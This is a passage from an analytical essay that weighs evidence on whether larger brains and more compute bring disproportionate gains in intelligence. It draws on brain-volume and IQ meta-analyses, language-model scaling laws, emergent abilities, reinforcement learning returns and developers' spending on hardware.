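Greenblatt's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap brain size explains. It takes about ten increases of 12% to get from the size of a chimpanzee's brain to that of a human's. At 0.3 SDs of IQ per increase, that adds about 3 SDs, or 45 points, so a person whose brain was chimpanzee-sized but otherwise human would have an IQ of about 55. People with an IQ of 55 can usually hold a conversation and learn many practical skills from others, which no chimpanzee comes close to doing. Either size matters much more between species than it does among people, or most of the gap has another cause.

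Neuron counts within our species suggest that the gap has another cause. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies in which average counts ranged from 10 to 21 billion cortical neurons. The lowest individual count was 7.2 billion, barely more than a chimpanzee's. The studies used different methods and included some old people, so this near match may not be real. But if it is, a person can manage with about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee has.

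AI Impacts' premise that brain size is the main relevant difference between humans and other apes therefore looks doubtful. Still, larger brains tend to help among monkeys and apes, and a larger brain may have been necessary for culture to start accumulating. This is a reason to expect larger AI models to be better, but it doesn't show how much better. For added hardware to bring disproportionate gains, size would have to matter far more across species than it seems to among people. The only known example is the human lineage, in which brain size, wiring, language and social learning all changed over the same few million years.

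## Does brain size explain differences between people?

Brain size is easier to study among people than across species, because thousands of volunteers have had both a brain scan and an intelligence test. Volunteers with larger brains tend to score higher, but only slightly. Most estimates of the correlation fall between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 means brain size doesn't help predict scores and 1 means it predicts them perfectly.

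### How strong the link is

In 1991, one of the first studies of this question to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence among 20 male students. Larger studies since then have found much weaker links. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) combined 148 samples with more than 8,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.24. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and again found an average of 0.24 for healthy people.

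Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argued that the true correlation is closer to 0.40. They took 32 samples of healthy adults from the 2015 data, roughly 2,000 people, and adjusted for the narrow range of ability in many of them. University students, for example, differ less in intelligence than the general population, which makes any correlation with intelligence look weaker. After this adjustment, the average correlation was 0.30 across all the samples and 0.39 in the studies with the best intelligence tests.

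The UK Biobank, a British health study, lets researchers use one big sample instead of combining many small ones. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), Nave, Jung and colleagues analysed 13,608 of its volunteers, all over 40, following a plan they had registered in advance. After controlling for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores on their main test. But that test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and people's scores at different sittings correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation with brain size to about 0.25.

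*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests into a single measure of general intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a later review, gives the correlation between this measure and brain size as 0.28 among 18,426 people.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Short tests measure intelligence with a lot of random error, which makes any real link look weaker. Gignac and Bates rated a study's testing as excellent if it used at least nine tests, covered at least three kinds of ability and took at least 40 minutes. In the larger 2022 data, the average correlation was 0.31 in studies with excellent testing and 0.19 in those with good testing.

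Selective publication, by contrast, inflates the reported correlation, because a small study that finds a strong link is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. In the 2015 data, published correlations averaged 0.30 and unpublished ones 0.17. By 2022 the gap among healthy people had narrowed to 0.25 versus 0.21, which could be chance. But reported correlations had fallen over the years, which suggests that the strong results in early small studies were partly due to chance.

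Pietschnig and colleagues then tried 432 reasonable combinations of which studies to include and how to analyse them. The average correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and the most extreme ones were also the least precise. When they applied nearly the same choices as Gignac and Bates to the larger set of studies, they got 0.34, so 0.40 is probably too high. The 0.3 in Greenblatt's calculation for Redwood Research is reasonable for a good test, though a little high if selective publication has inflated the results.

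### What this means for one person

At a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is one standard deviation (about 12%) larger than average can expect an IQ of about 104 instead of 100. This is a very weak prediction. Without knowing a person's brain size, a guess of 100 would typically be off by 15 points, and knowing it reduces the error only to about 14.6. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher IQ about 58% of the time. At a correlation of 0.40, it would be 63%.

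Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in scores that brain size can explain. That share is 4% at a correlation of 0.2, about 6% at 0.24 and 16% at 0.4. So even if the correlation is entirely causal, brain size explains only a small part of the differences in intelligence that the brain scaling argument attributes to it.

But the small share of variation that brain size explains doesn't show that a much larger brain would bring little benefit. If every student in a class studied for between 9 and 11 hours, study time would explain very little of the difference in their marks, yet a student who studied for 100 hours might do far better. Human brains also differ fairly little in size. The argument depends on how much ability each increase in size adds. Nave and colleagues estimated that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume goes with 0.14 standard deviations of test performance,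 or about 2 IQ points.

### Whether larger brains cause higher scores

Something other than brain size could produce the correlation with intelligence. People with larger brains may have had better schools or health care, and some genes may affect brain size and intelligence separately. Using the brain more might also make it larger. Nave and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out these explanations, although the correlation stayed at 0.19 when they controlled for neighbourhood deprivation and place of birth instead of genetic ancestry.

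Ageing, which Greenblatt allowed for when he lowered his estimate, is a less likely explanation. In the 2022 data, the average correlation was the same for children and adolescents as for adults, at 0.24. It was no weaker (0.28) in studies that measured the space inside the skull, which doesn't shrink with age as the brain does.

Nave and colleagues measured grey matter, white matter and the fluid around the brain separately. Grey matter, which holds the neurons' cell bodies and most of their connections, had the strongest link with scores, as we would expect if extra neurons helped people think. But the volume of fluid also had a weak link of its own. Since the fluid doesn't process information, at least some of the correlation probably has nothing to do with the brain's computing power.

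Comparing siblings can rule out many of the other explanations. Siblings usually share a home, a neighbourhood and a family income, so none of these can explain why the sibling with the larger brain would score higher. Early sibling studies didn't find this pattern, but they had fewer than 100 people, and even a study of 100 has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used larger samples and found that the link holds within families.

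Siblings still inherit different genes, however, and a gene could affect both brain size and intelligence. Elliott, Belsky and colleagues (2019), in *A Polygenic Score for Higher Educational Attainment is Associated with Larger Brains*, found that people with more of the genetic variants linked to longer schooling tend to have larger brains. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci*, used data on the brains of 47,316 people and identified genes linked to both brain volume and intelligence. Such genes might raise intelligence by enlarging the brain, or they might affect brain size and intelligence independently.

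Lee and colleagues tried to tell these apart by checking whether the overlap runs in both directions. If larger brains make people more intelligent, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also go with better performance. But many variants that improve performance should have no effect on brain size, because they work in some other way. They found this pattern, using years of education as a proxy for intelligence.

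This is fairly good evidence that size has some effect. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, explain that genetic studies support much stronger conclusions about causes than most observational research, partly because their results hold up within families. But years of education is a rough proxy for intelligence, and the same pattern could arise if whatever makes brains larger also tends to improve their wiring. The pattern also doesn't show how much of the 0.24 is causal.

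### Men's and women's brains

In Nave and colleagues' sample, the average man's brain was larger than the average woman's by about 1.6 times the typical spread within each sex. If brain size had the same effect between the sexes as it seems to have within each, men's average IQ would be about 4 to 6 points higher than women's. But the differences on the UK Biobank's tests were small, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports very small or no sex differences in average intelligence.

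Within each sex, the usual link between brain size and intelligence still holds, and it is about equally strong for men and women. Other features of the brain, such as women's thicker cortex, probably make up for the difference in size. So a correlation among people with similar brains can mislead when it is used to compare two groups whose brains also differ in structure. For the same reason, Pietschnig and colleagues warned in 2015 against treating brain size as a direct stand-in for intelligence, even though it is tempting to explain human evolution that way.

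### Extending the line to a brain ten times as large

Greenblatt's range of 3 to 6 SDs of IQ per tenfold increase in compute assumes that each SD of brain volume adds 0.3 SDs of IQ. The estimate is proportional to that number. The right-hand column below accounts for developers increasing training data along with model size.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | SDs of IQ from a brain ten times as large | SDs of IQ from ten times the compute |
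|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest average in the 2022 analysis | 2 | 1 |
| 0.19 | Nave and colleagues, with controls | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.24 | Average for healthy people in 2022 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | Greenblatt's assumption | 6 | 3 |
| 0.40 | Gignac and Bates | 8 | 4 |

Every correlation in the table except the lowest gives a gain larger than the 1.2 SDs that Greenblatt estimated, mainly from the record of AI models. But the table's figures depend on each correlation being entirely causal. If only half of the 0.24 correlation is an effect of brain size, ten times the compute brings 1.2 SDs, which matches Greenblatt's estimate.

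A much larger problem is that the calculation extrapolates far beyond any brain that researchers have measured. In a sample as big as Nave and colleagues', the largest brain would typically be about 4 SDs above average, or roughly 1.6 times average size. The tenfold brain would be about 20 SDs above average, five times as far as the largest brain in such a sample.

Very different curves relating brain volume to IQ would fit the same people equally well. Suppose that each SD of brain volume adds 0.24 SDs of IQ up to 4 SDs above average. If extra volume adds nothing beyond that point, a brain ten times the average size brings a gain of about 1 SD of IQ. If each further SD adds 0.48 SDs instead, the gain is almost 9 SDs. No study of living people could distinguish these two cases, because they differ only beyond 4 SDs above average.

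Even within the range of the data, the relationship isn't clearly a straight line. Nave and colleagues found that it seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with unusually large or small brains. According to Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Don’t Mean Higher IQ*, people with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average. The condition can harm the brain in other ways, so this doesn't show that a well-designed larger brain would do badly. But adding volume isn't enough if the rest of the design doesn't suit it. A developer can adjust a larger model to suit its size, whereas a person can't redesign their brain.

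IQ becomes hard to interpret at such extremes because it ranks people against each other. Only about one person in a billion would score 6 SDs above average, so no test could establish what level of performance that score corresponds to or whether a larger brain had reached it.

Chimpanzees provide the only rough check on Greenblatt's line outside the human range. Their brains are about 10 SDs below the human average in size, half as far from it as the tenfold brain. Even at that distance, the line predicts far more ability than chimpanzees have, though differences in wiring may explain this.

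## What more compute has done for AI systems

AI developers have enlarged their systems tenfold many times, which nobody can do with a human brain. Their results are the most direct evidence on returns to hardware. More compute has improved AI systems by almost every measure, but whether the gains are disproportionate to the added hardware depends on the measure.

### Scaling laws

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The better it predicts the next token, the lower its loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as compute grew. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11% when the model was the best size for that compute. This pattern held over a roughly hundred-million-fold range of compute.

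Some details of these experiments favour the brain scaling argument. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same loss, as we would expect if a larger brain gets more out of the same experience. The arrangement of a model's parts mattered little. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Among these models, then, size mattered far more than shape, much as AI Impacts' premise about humans and other apes requires. But the models all shared one basic design, the transformer, and human and chimpanzee brains may differ in more than their proportions.

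Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this advice, and many of the largest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored more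 than 7 percentage points higher.

The earlier team went wrong partly because they used the same training schedule for every run. A schedule sets how quickly the adjustments to a model shrink during training, and one designed for a long run makes a shorter run look worse than it should. Most of their models were also very small.

Chinchilla is a problem for anyone who equates model size with brain size and expects size alone to bring the gains. With the hardware held fixed, the smaller model was better because it had learned from more text. Developers have since moved further in this direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run.

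### What ten times the compute does to the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, the loss is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other terms shrink as the model gets larger and trains on more text. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer can use ten times Chinchilla's compute by multiplying both *N* and *D* by the square root of 10:

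| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Total loss (rounded separately) | 1.937 | 1.865 |

The loss falls by 3.7%. This means the smaller model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 14.4%, and the larger one 15.5%.

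The formula also implies that no increase in compute could halve Chinchilla's loss. Even if *N* and *D* grew without end, the loss would fall only 13% below Chinchilla's. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it does allow the loss to halve, although his team noted that the curve must flatten eventually.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found mistakes in the published fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart. The published formula fitted these runs badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded 0.2849 to 0.28 in their paper, which matters when *D* is in the hundreds of billions. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as one of their lead authors later confirmed. The published formula implied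 that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20.

The corrected formula supports the ratio of 20:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Here the same tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 2.7%, because the floor is higher and less of the loss can be removed.

Neither version predicts reliably far beyond the runs it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann's type of formula by predicting large runs from smaller ones, and found that the predictions were poor and got worse as the difference in compute grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* also treats scaling laws as local descriptions of particular experiments, since the slope can change from one experiment to another. But no published version predicts gains close to proportional to hardware.

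### How small improvements lengthen tasks

A slightly better guess can matter a great deal when a task needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It completes a task of *t* steps with probability p^t. The length it completes half the time is therefore:

H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps completed half the time |
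|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the tasks the model can finish ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short tests can understate the benefits of more compute. If customers pay for AI by the length of the jobs it can finish, a modest improvement in accuracy may be worth a lot.

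By the same formula, *H* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate when errors are rare, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. For task length to grow faster than compute, ten times the compute would have to cut the error rate by more than a factor of ten. In the two versions of Hoffmann's formula, tenfold compute removes only between 29% and 34% of the loss above the floor. If the error rate on each step fell by the same proportion, tasks would become about 1.4 to 1.5 times longer. Nobody has established that step errors follow the loss so closely, but the compounding of steps can't create disproportionate returns without a steep fall in errors.

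Sinha and colleagues tested models directly on long tasks, using a game that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted clearly longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't appear to shrink. However, the experiment compared at most four sizes from any one family of models, too few to establish a curve.

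The models did worse than the formula predicts because their errors weren't independent. When the experimenters inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later turns. Making the models larger did not solve this problem, but letting them reason before answering did, at least in the models the team tested.

Reasoning also made a much larger difference than size when the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Even models with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without reasoning, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. The task is artificial, and a system that does well on it may still fail at real work, where it has to choose its own steps, though real work also often allows it to correct mistakes.

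METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its figures give a rough check on whether task length has outpaced compute. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that the length of task the best systems complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (about 3 times a year) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17 times a year). In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute used the length that systems complete 80% of the time and gave a doubling time of 4.2 months (about 7 times a year).

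*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute has grown roughly 10 times a year, and Greenblatt estimates 15 times. So task length has grown more slowly than effective compute by two of the three measurements, and slightly faster by the third. METR later corrected its model, lowering recent values by up to 20%, which would make the fastest trend somewhat slower. Measured by task length, returns may be roughly proportional to effective compute, which is far better than returns measured by loss but short of the explosive growth that the brain scaling argument requires.

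### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that large models had and small ones lacked. They called them emergent because extrapolating from smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores jumped at 13 billion.

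Another case shows how experts can mistake a lack of hardware for a design flaw. In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the design was to blame and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. A smaller PaLM model with roughly GPT-3's compute had also failed.

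The scoring method may produce some of these jumps. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% and then 77%. The model's skill improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

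In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University argued that sudden jumps in AI performance were mainly a result of how tests were scored. They found that most of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests came from a few scoring methods that give no credit for partial success. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was gradual. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition systems, where nobody had thought there were any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

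Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six tests with sudden jumps, they found that the loss improved even among models that scored no better than chance, which supports the idea of hidden gradual progress. But scores also jumped on some multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be nearly right. And the gradual improvement in loss didn't enable them to predict the model size at which scores would jump.

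Researchers still disagree about whether emergent abilities really exist. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, has a section on this question and also describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks that are hard to predict from smaller models. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Someone who needs the right answer to a sum gets little from one with four of its five digits right, so the jump is real for that person even if the scoring method explains it.

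However, these jumps are weak evidence for a discontinuity in AI as a whole. The models compared are often so far apart in size that a smooth rise between them would look like a jump on the chart. The two PaLM models in the Word in Context example, for instance, had 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Each jump also affects only one narrow skill. If hundreds of skills improve suddenly at different model sizes, their average may still rise smoothly. Overall ability would jump only if many important skills improved suddenly at about the same size, and these results give no particular reason to expect that.

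### Training compute and search in board games

Board games make the effects of compute easier to measure, because programs can play each other thousands of times. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones trained programs similar to AlphaZero to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex works on a board of any size, so he could experiment on small boards, which takes less compute. He found that the results predicted those on larger boards.

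Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised a program's rating by about 500 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. A program with a 500-point advantage wins about 95% of its games, so ten times the compute gives it odds of about 18 to 1. By this measure, returns are slightly disproportionate. They stop once a program plays perfectly, which takes relatively little compute on a small board.

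Jones also found that training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search per move to play equally well. A developer can therefore often get a stronger system by adding either kind of compute, and a comparison that counts only training compute may be misleading about what hardware achieved.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

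That problem became much more serious for language models in 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and it works through a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed very roughly ten times as much ordinary training to match o1 on tests of mathematics and science. Yet o1's extra training probably increased total training compute by less than 20%.

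The researchers tried to find out how much of such gains came from the training itself. They compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the improvement to the new training and half to the longer answers. That split depends on how long the model thinks, and on the assumption that the two versions were otherwise much the same. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and the models gained little at creative writing or at guessing where someone took a photograph.

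Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. He used two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

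A later graph covering both o1 and its successor, o3, fits this estimate. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord also found that inference compute had much the same effect on several other models and tests. But his comparison relies on graphs from OpenAI alone, and the company had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original pair. The two-to-one ratio could differ for tasks unlike contest mathematics.

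Ord then combined his ratio with Jones's results and estimates from Epoch AI. He concluded that compute for reinforcement learning might have to grow a millionfold to bring as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute for ordinary training, which is about the increase from one numbered GPT model to the next. Each step in that calculation is rough, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor.

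Scaling up reinforcement learning was still well worthwhile at first, despite these poor returns, because it began as a tiny part of training. In Ord's illustration, it added 1% to the compute of ordinary training for o1 and 10% for o3, so a tenfold increase raised total training compute by only 9%. Once the two kinds of training use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's Grok 4 had apparently reached that point by July 2025.

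This is a small example of gains from hardware suddenly becoming available. A new method let developers use extra compute at very little cost, because they already owned far more hardware than the method needed. The gains came quickly but in several steps, each with a new model.

In October 2025, Ord expected progress from added compute to slow once reinforcement learning became expensive, but overall progress has continued since then. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, with no clear slowdown. This doesn't refute his comparison, because better algorithms and longer thinking also raise the index.

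### Gains measured against people

To compare AI progress with the evidence from brains, we need it in SDs of human ability. Greenblatt's figure of about 1 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute comes mostly from exams. In a footnote to his article for Redwood Research, he converts the percentile scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into SDs and takes the difference:

- 0.5 on the SAT, a test for American college applicants
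- 1.0 on the mathematical part of the GRE, a test for postgraduate applicants
- 1.2 on the LSAT, a law school entrance test
- 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE
- 1.9 on an advanced school exam in calculus

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 1.2 standard deviations (SDs). GPT-4 had about 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so the gain per tenfold increase is between 0.8 and 1.2 SDs.

Greenblatt finds a similar gain among reasoning models. On programming contests and the AIME, o1 did about 1 SD better than its preview version, and o3 did about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the earlier increase was about as large. But both increases were only in the compute used for reinforcement learning. If Ord's illustration is roughly right, o3 improved on o1 about as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, with only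 9% more total training compute.

Greenblatt's estimate of 2 to 4 SDs for Go comes from one training run of AlphaGo Zero. Between the 15th and 40th hours, the program went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat better than the best. It gained about 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or roughly 4 SDs per tenfold increase. Greenblatt thinks that rate is too high. A program can improve unusually fast late in a run as the training adjustments get smaller, and the final version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. The program also searched through possible moves while playing, and he suspects the gain might be closer to 1 SD without that search.

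A 2026 online essay gives a much higher estimate for language models, about 50 IQ points (3.3 SDs) for ten times the effective training compute, with a range of 25 to 100 points. On a typical AI test, systems go from almost all wrong answers to almost all right ones in about a year, during which effective compute grows about tenfold. On an IQ test, people's chance of answering a typical question correctly goes from 10% to 90% as their IQs rise by about 50 points. The 50-point estimate assumes that these two changes cover the same range of ability.

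This method assumes that a test distinguishes between AI systems about as sharply as an IQ question distinguishes between people. One reader objected that the designers of AI tests choose how hard to make them, so the tests would produce similar curves however fast AI improved. Developers also train their systems for the skills that popular tests measure, which makes scores on those tests rise faster than general ability.

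Complete IQ tests with questions kept off the internet give a much lower figure. The best AI systems scored about 90 in early 2024 and about 125 by the first half of 2026, a gain of 15 to 20 points a year. According to the essay, this is an underestimate, because AI systems are very good at some kinds of question and bad at others, and their weakest skills hold down the total. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a system with a high average may still be unable to do a whole job.

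| Evidence | What grew tenfold | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Effective training compute | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Programming and mathematics, o1-preview to o3 | Compute for reinforcement learning | about 1 |
| Complete IQ tests, 2024 to 2026 | Effective training compute, over about a year | 1 to 1.3 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Compute within one training run | 2 to 4 |
| Steepness of curves on AI and IQ tests | Effective training compute | 3.3 (1.7 to 6.7) |

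Estimates based on language models' actual scores cluster around 1 SD. The higher estimates come either from Go, which has a clear winner and allows unlimited practice, or from an indirect argument about the shape of curves. The Go results suggest that steeper returns are possible when a system can generate its own training data and always learns whether it succeeded. Of the tasks language models do, mathematics and programming come closest to meeting these conditions, so returns could be higher there than in law or management.

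A constant gain for every tenfold increase also means that each SD takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so returns measured in SDs diminish steeply. Roughly the same improvement looks disproportionate when Greenblatt describes it by rank. He estimates that ten times the effective compute improves a system's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20, for example from 1,000th to 50th. He thinks SDs are the better measure overall, though rank may work better near the top of the human range. The choice of measure changes only how the improvement is described. Whether a 20-fold improvement in rank is worth more than a tenfold increase in hardware depends on what people will pay for a better system.

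### How much of the gain comes from hardware

Most of these estimates use effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, whereas the brain scaling argument is about hardware alone. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide the yearly growth in effective compute into three factors. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on them rises by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10.

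On those figures, physical compute grows 3.75 times a year. At 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase, hardware adds about 0.7 SDs a year and better algorithms add about 0.6. Genewein and colleagues also mention a newer estimate that algorithms become 6 times as efficient each year, which would mean they add about 0.9 SDs, more than hardware does. Attributing all the progress to hardware would overestimate its returns by a factor of about two.

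This division works only if an algorithm saves the same share of compute on a small machine as on a large one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the most important algorithms don't. Josephson and his colleagues tested several improvements on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three of them together had the same effect as a 3.5-fold increase in compute. The transformer, by contrast, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale but saves little at small scale. Josephson estimates that inventions of this kind may account for about 99% of the savings from better algorithms.

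Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in training methods. Training on many tasks written as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse on new tasks, and improved performance only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Researchers who tried this method only on small models could easily have abandoned it.

Tom Davidson has questioned how much this matters. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that an experiment a leading company now calls small may use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many improvements that show up only at scale. He also acknowledges that nearly all the examples his team found were the transformer or its derivatives. The 99% figure therefore depends heavily on one invention. Genewein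 and colleagues instead attribute most of the improvement to many small changes.

If Josephson is right, nobody can say how much of the progress hardware alone would have produced. Larger machines without the transformer would have achieved much less, and so would the transformer on the machines of twenty years ago. This supports Ngo's guess that compute and insight have become complements. If they have, an idea that looks unimpressive in a small test could bring a large gain the first time it is tested at large scale.

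## Whether AI developers left cheap hardware gains unused

If an idea can look unimpressive until somebody runs it at large scale, it matters how long developers wait before they try. In its economic reply, AI Impacts assumes that they don't wait long. Developers' purchases since about 2010 test this assumption, and most of the industry was slow at least once.

### From a gaming computer to half a billion dollars

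Few people took neural networks seriously in 2010. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen recalls that everyone who truly believed in them would have fitted into one conference room, and that networks for reading handwritten digits had one or two million parameters. People usually date the change to 2012, when a graduate student trained AlexNet, a program that recognises objects in photographs, on two gaming graphics cards in a computer that cost perhaps $1,500.

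Far more powerful machines already existed, but the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1998 that AI researchers would have to wait for computing power to become affordable, because supercomputers were used for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, said that besides hardware, the field lacked large sets of labelled data and the conviction that the approach would work. Few companies had much money at stake in neural networks then, so the economic reply implies no strong prediction about those years.

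Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train in 2020, and Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, cost around $500 million in 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, spending grew about 2.4-fold a year and compute about 4.2-fold.

Growth like this could mean that developers had been buying far too little hardware and were catching up. Under the purchase model, it could also mean that they were buying the right amount all along. Suppose that each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute every year and that *a*, the financial returns to hardware, is about 0.7. A developer that always buys the right amount will then multiply its spending by 2.5 every year. Better algorithms would produce the same growth with a lower *a*. So we can't tell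 from the overall trend whether developers neglected anything. For that we need a case where a developer could have afforded a much larger purchase that would have paid off, but nobody made it.

### Could somebody have built GPT-3 earlier?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. With 175 billion parameters, it was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and about ten times as large as its nearest rival, Microsoft's Turing-NLG. It could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 mostly couldn't. This surprised Gwern, who had thought the gains from size might fade by about 100 billion parameters.

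The $5 million spent on GPT-3 was a lot for a university group, enough to pay more than a handful of researchers for a year, but very little for a large company. Gwern compares it with the Manhattan Project, which cost nearly ten thousand times as much. Google's DeepMind had already used half as much compute as GPT-3 took on the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

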